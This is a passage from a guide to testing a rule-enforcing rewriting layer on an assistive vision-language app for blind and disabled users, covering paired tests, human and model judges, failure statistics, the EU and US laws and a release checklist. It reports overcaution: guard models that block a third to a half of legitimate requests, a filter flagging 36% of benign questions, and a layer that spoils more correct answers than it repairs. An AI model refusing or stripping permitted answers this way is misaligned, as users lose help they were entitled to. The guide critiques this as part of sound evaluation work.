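5. **Record misses and false alarms together,** with separate totals for each hazard.
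6. **Repeat the test after every change** to the base model, detector, rewriter, speech recogniser or instructions.

The fifth step prevents the common mistake of favoring a layer that blocks too much. In Zhang and colleagues' smart-home test, a system that blocked every command would have been 82% accurate, because most cases called for inaction. Pal and colleagues found that a small model let through 11% of general attacks, compared with 15% for the model they chose. But the small model also blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests, while the chosen one blocked at most 1%. Legitimate questions that contain alarming words also need their own test cases. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an untrained input filter wrongly flagged 85 of 238 such questions (36%).

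Invented results for 100 pairs show how a developer might read the two columns:

| Condition | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 6 | 5 |
| Repeated without changes | 7 | 5 |
| Reworded answers | 15 | 6 |
| Medicine leaflet added | 13 | 2 |

Repeating the test gave almost the same results, so the nine extra misses after rewording are probably real. The leaflet reduced false alarms while misses more than doubled, so a developer who counted only complaints about blocked answers would welcome the change.

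Versions of the same case tend to fail together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate cases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 1,220 actions that came from only 58 requests, so they warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow. If a layer misses none of 100 separate cases, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 separate cases without a miss, which is a reasonable number to test for a hazard such as a wrong dose.

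A new base model requires a retest even if the guard stays the same. Among the models in She and colleagues' study, Gemma 7B gave answers that led to the fewest changed verdicts for two of the guards and the most for another. Microsoft also advises developers to repeat their measurements after adding filters.

The retest should include cases that nobody used to fix the layer, or it will mostly measure how well the developer patched known failures. Pal and colleagues set such cases aside and measured 96.0% accuracy on them after one round of corrections, compared with 92.4% for the original policy on another part of the data. They then ran each new policy silently alongside the old one, compared the decisions, and let the new one block answers for a limited share of traffic before switching over. An assistive product could do the same, using the old version for answers about roads and doses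 until the new one had passed.

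## Testing with users and deciding whether to release

A layer can pass every bypass test and still leave users worse off than the base model alone would, so a developer also needs to compare the model with and without the layer. No standard method for judging visual descriptions had emerged by 2024, according to *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. In that study, the researchers asked users about satisfaction and trust but scored accuracy themselves. Measuring these separately is a good starting point for an acceptance test.

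### One draft, two versions

The photographs and questions should come from people who will use the product. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel had each participant compare descriptions of the same six images and of two images the participant chose. The shared images make participants' ratings comparable, and the images they chose add cases the developer didn't think of.

For each question, the developer saves the base model's draft and runs the layer on that same draft. Generating a second draft would mix the layer's effect with the base model's ordinary variation. The test then needs five separate scores:

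| Score | What to measure | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Answers that follow every rule that applies | A reviewer, or software for format rules |
| Correctness | Answers that match the photograph and answer the question | A sighted person with the photograph |
| Information lost | Necessary facts missing from the answer, using a list written before the test | A reviewer with the draft |
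| Delay | Time from the end of the question to the first useful word, including the slowest 5% | Software |
| Task success | Whether the user did what they set out to do | The user and an observer |

Compliance alone is not enough to justify releasing the layer. Suppose that in a test of 300 questions, the layer raises the number of compliant answers from 210 to 288 but lowers the number of correct answers from 255 to 243. A developer who looked only at compliance would miss the drop in correct answers and release the layer.

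Pairing also makes the loss easier to detect. Suppose the layer repaired four wrong answers and spoiled 16 correct ones. If repairs and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. With two unrelated sets of 300 questions, the same drop from 85% to 81% would be within the range of differences that chance produces about 20% of the time. The developer can also read the 16 spoiled answers to see which rule caused the errors.

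In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in audio descriptions for online videos. Adding expert guidelines to a simple prompt raised the share of on-screen text that reached the listener from 47% to 69%. But the longer descriptions overlapped with the video's speech for an average of 59 seconds in videos of about five minutes. Giving the model a transcript and a word limit for each pause cut the overlap to 13 seconds.

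Venugopalan and colleagues recommend rejecting any system that overlaps too much speech before comparing the rest on quality. Teams evaluating a rewriting layer need to follow the same order, rejecting versions that fail a set limit before comparing the others.

### Who should score the answers

Disabled users should judge whether an answer is clear and useful, without knowing which version they are hearing. Someone who knows that a version is "safer" may forgive its extra length. In the audio description study, seven blind and low-vision people each compared AI and professional descriptions of four videos without knowing the source, and the researchers balanced the order. Participants preferred the professional version in 53.6% of comparisons.

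The same listeners can't check a description against what it describes. Their ratings of accuracy had no significant relationship with either of two automatic accuracy scores. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that people without visual access judge accuracy partly by whether a description is plausible and consistent. They could therefore rate a confidently stated mistake highly, so a sighted checker has to score correctness separately.

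In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind and low-vision people rated descriptions without knowing their source. They preferred a short overview followed by details, and wanted directions and distances instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. Twenty-five sighted people then rated a larger set on things they could see, such as direction, distance and hazards. Kim and colleagues did not ask them to rate fear, because sighted people can't judge how frightening an answer is to a blind pedestrian.

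Sighted reviewers can catch some unclear answers by reading them before they see the picture. In *Evaluation of Automated Image Descriptions for Visually Impaired Students*, Hoppe (2021) had raters score two descriptions of each image before seeing it, then check them against the image. But the test asked 15 questions about each of 18 descriptions, and Hoppe could analyse results from only the six raters who had finished at least 14. A shorter questionnaire would probably have kept more raters.

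For a listening test, both versions need the same voice and the same pause before speech, or listeners will be able to tell from the delay which one went through the layer. Everything else should match the product. Venugopalan and colleagues' video player cut off a description as soon as someone in the video spoke, so participants never heard the overlaps the researchers were measuring.

The American Foundation for the Blind recommends testing with diverse disabled users. For a visual description app, that includes people blind from birth, people who lost their sight later and people with some vision. Deaf readers should score captions, and people who use communication aids should score changes to their own sentences.

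### Completing the task

An assistant may answer each question correctly and still not help the user complete the task. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with a sighted helper on the phone. The helper spoke up when something relevant came into view, but the agent did not start a new action in response to the video. A close analysis of two recordings can't give a success rate, but it shows a kind of failure that scoring single answers would miss.

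A live test should alternate which version people use first. Each person should get a different but equally hard task each time, because someone who has already found a stain knows where it is. The observer records whether the person finished without help, how long it took and whether they acted on a wrong answer. Road tasks should take place on a closed course with a mobility instructor, and medicine tasks should use empty packets.

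### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is p, one answer passes with probability 1 − p, and n separate answers all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 answers, 0.05^(1/300) is 0.9901, so the failure rate could be as high as 0.99%. For eight answers, 0.05^(1/8) is 0.688, so it could be as high as 31.2%. Even if all eight people in a trial the size of Audo-Sight's finished a task safely, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be nearly one in three.

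| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance and use new ones after fixing a failure.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty people asking 15 questions each provide 300 answers, but one person's blurry camera could affect all 15 of theirs. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 answers carry about as much information as

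300 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 125

independent ones. A clean result then rules out only rates above about 2.4%. More people with fewer questions each would give a stronger result for the same amount of work.

The acceptable failure rate for a hazard depends on how often it comes up as well as how serious it is. At a failure rate of 1%, an app that answers 10,000 medicine questions a month would give 100 wrong answers a month.

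### Language models as judges

Few developers can pay people to score thousands of answers after every update, so many use a language model as a judge. A model does this best when it can compare the original answer with the rewrite and the question is narrow, such as whether the rewrite still contains the warning. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) limited its judge to this sort of comparison and measured the judge's agreement with human annotators. A text-only judge can't check whether a medicine label reads 5 ml, and no model can determine whether a blind person found an answer usable.

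Some judges are also consistently more lenient than others. Venugopalan and colleagues had Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models score the same descriptions, and the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.74. A developer should therefore use the same judge for both versions, and it should not be the model that the layer uses as its detector. Judges can also favour the longer answer or the first one, so the developer should have each pair judged in both orders to offset the effect of position.

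Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a judge's score. People first label a sample of answers, which gives q₁, the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of bad answers that it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge will on average accept

p̂ = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

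θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues give an example of a judge that marks 90% of correct outputs as correct (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of incorrect outputs as incorrect (q₀ = 0.7). With that judge, a perfect system would score 90% and a system that was always wrong would score 30%. If a system's true accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, its measured score would rise from 78% to 84%.

The correction has its own margin of error. If people label 100 good and 100 bad answers, a corrected score of 90% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, no matter how many answers the judge scores. The human-labeled sample also has to include answers from both versions, because rewriting may make mistakes sound more convincing. The judge would then catch fewer of them, and the layer would look better than it is.

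The correction isn't enough for rare hazards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. The example judge would reject about 100 good answers and have a 30% chance of accepting the bad one. People should therefore score every test answer about doses, roads and self-harm. The judge can help with wording and completeness.

### After release

People use a product differently once they trust it. Rudaz and colleagues cite a diary study in which blind and low-vision users began to use a describing app for high-stakes tasks, such as inspecting medical records, as their trust grew. A layer that passed a test made up mostly of household questions may have to handle far more medical ones a few months later.

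Logs can show this change without storing anyone's photographs. For each answer, the layer can record which rule fired, what action the layer took, the delay and the software versions. Even the entry "medicine rule fired" reveals something about a person's health, so the log should leave out names and exact times, and the company should delete it after a fixed period. With the user's permission, an error report can also include the photograph, the draft and the final answer.

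Reporting an error has to be as easy as asking a question. A blind user could say "report that", and a deaf user could press a button beside the caption. The developer should then tell the user what it found. Reports will undercount errors because users miss many of them, so the developer should also run a fixed set of test questions every day and have people check a sample of answers from users who have agreed to share them.

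Every rule needs a named owner who knows why it exists, reads the reports about it and can switch it off. Otherwise a rule like Audo-Sight's colour ban may stay in place because nobody has the authority to remove it.

When the base model changes, the developer should run a new paired test and new bypass tests. If the supplier allows it, the developer should stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed. If the supplier changes models without notice, the developer may learn of the change only from the daily questions.

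### Laws and standards in the EU and the US

None of the laws below is specifically about rewriting layers. Which ones apply depends on the product that contains the layer and on who provides it.

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2025, and an amendment published in July 2026 delayed some of its duties. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, audio, images or video to mark that output. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Where the Act requires a company to tell people about AI, the notice must be accessible, as Agent Liability EU explains in its guide to Article 50, so a small printed label would not be enough for a blind listener.

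Stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. The amended Act defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety, which seems to describe a layer that blocks wrong doses. To be high-risk, the layer would also have to be part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs a third-party assessment. Emotion recognition is on a separate high-risk list, so an app that guesses people's moods from their faces could fall under these duties even if it is not a medical device.

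High-risk systems must also meet EU accessibility requirements, according to Article 16 as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). A high-risk system on the market before its deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the base model might count as such a change, so the developer should get legal advice first.

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), covers a fixed list of consumer products and services that includes e-readers, banking, e-books and online shopping, but not assistive apps as a category. A bank's talking assistant would probably be covered, while a free app that describes photographs might not be. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million are exempt.

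In the US, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives state and local governments another year to make their websites and apps accessible. The required standard is WCAG 2.1 Level AA (Campus Technology, *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance*, 2026), not the WCAG 3.0 draft. The federal health department, HHS (2026), similarly extended its deadline for organisations it funds. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the HHS rule also covers apps that a hospital provides through a contract or licence, so a private developer may have to comply to sell to a hospital.

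| Law | Who has to comply | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Providers of systems that generate synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly providers of listed uses and of safety components in regulated products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| European Accessibility Act | Providers of listed products and services | 28 June 2025 |
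| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title II web rule | State and local governments | 26 April 2027, or 26 April 2028 for those serving under 50,000 people |
| Section 504 web rule | Organisations with HHS funding | 11 May 2027, or 10 May 2028 with fewer than 15 employees |

WCAG mainly covers whether people can perceive and operate an interface. An app could meet every WCAG requirement and still read out the wrong dose, so legal compliance can't replace the acceptance test. Laws on medical devices, data protection and product liability may also apply.

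### Release checklist

The thresholds below are suggested starting points that no law or study sets. They are stricter where users often ask the question and a failure could cause serious injury. Delay means the longest time the layer adds to an answer, excluding the slowest 5% of answers.

| Failure | Limit in separate test cases | Longest added delay | When to switch the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
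| False assurance about a road | 0 in 3,000 | 0.2 seconds, using recorded sentences | One confirmed case |
| Wrong dose or missing medicine warning | 0 in 3,000 | 5 seconds | One confirmed case |
| Talk of self-harm without a handover | 0 in 300, reviewed by clinicians | 1 second | Never. Send all such conversations to a person while fixing the fault. |
| Naming a stranger from their face | 0 in 300 | 1 second | One confirmed case |
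| Other hazard left out or mentioned late | 8 in 300 | 1 second | Over 5% of a checked sample |
| Acceptable answer refused or stripped of a necessary fact | 8 in 300 | 1 second | Over 5% of a checked sample |
| Poor wording or format | 21 in 300 | 1 second | Over 10% of a checked sample |

Eight failures in 300 are few enough to rule out a true failure rate of 5%, and 21 failures in 300 are few enough to rule out 10%. A small company that can't collect 3,000 medicine labels can still release an app that reads the product's name and sends questions about doses to a pharmacist.

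Before release, the developer should also be able to tick every item here:

- [ ] The layer does not spoil more correct answers than it repairs.
- [ ] Disabled users scored both versions without knowing which was which, and completed live tasks.
- [ ] The final version passed the meaning checks and the bypass tests on every route to the user.
- [ ] People scored all the test answers about roads, doses and self-harm.
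- [ ] Users can report an error, hear why something is missing and reach a person.
- [ ] The logs contain no photographs or conversations without permission.
- [ ] Each rule has a named owner and a review date.
- [ ] The previous version is ready to restore, and a change of base model triggers a full retest.
- [ ] Someone has checked which laws apply in each country and recorded the date of the check.
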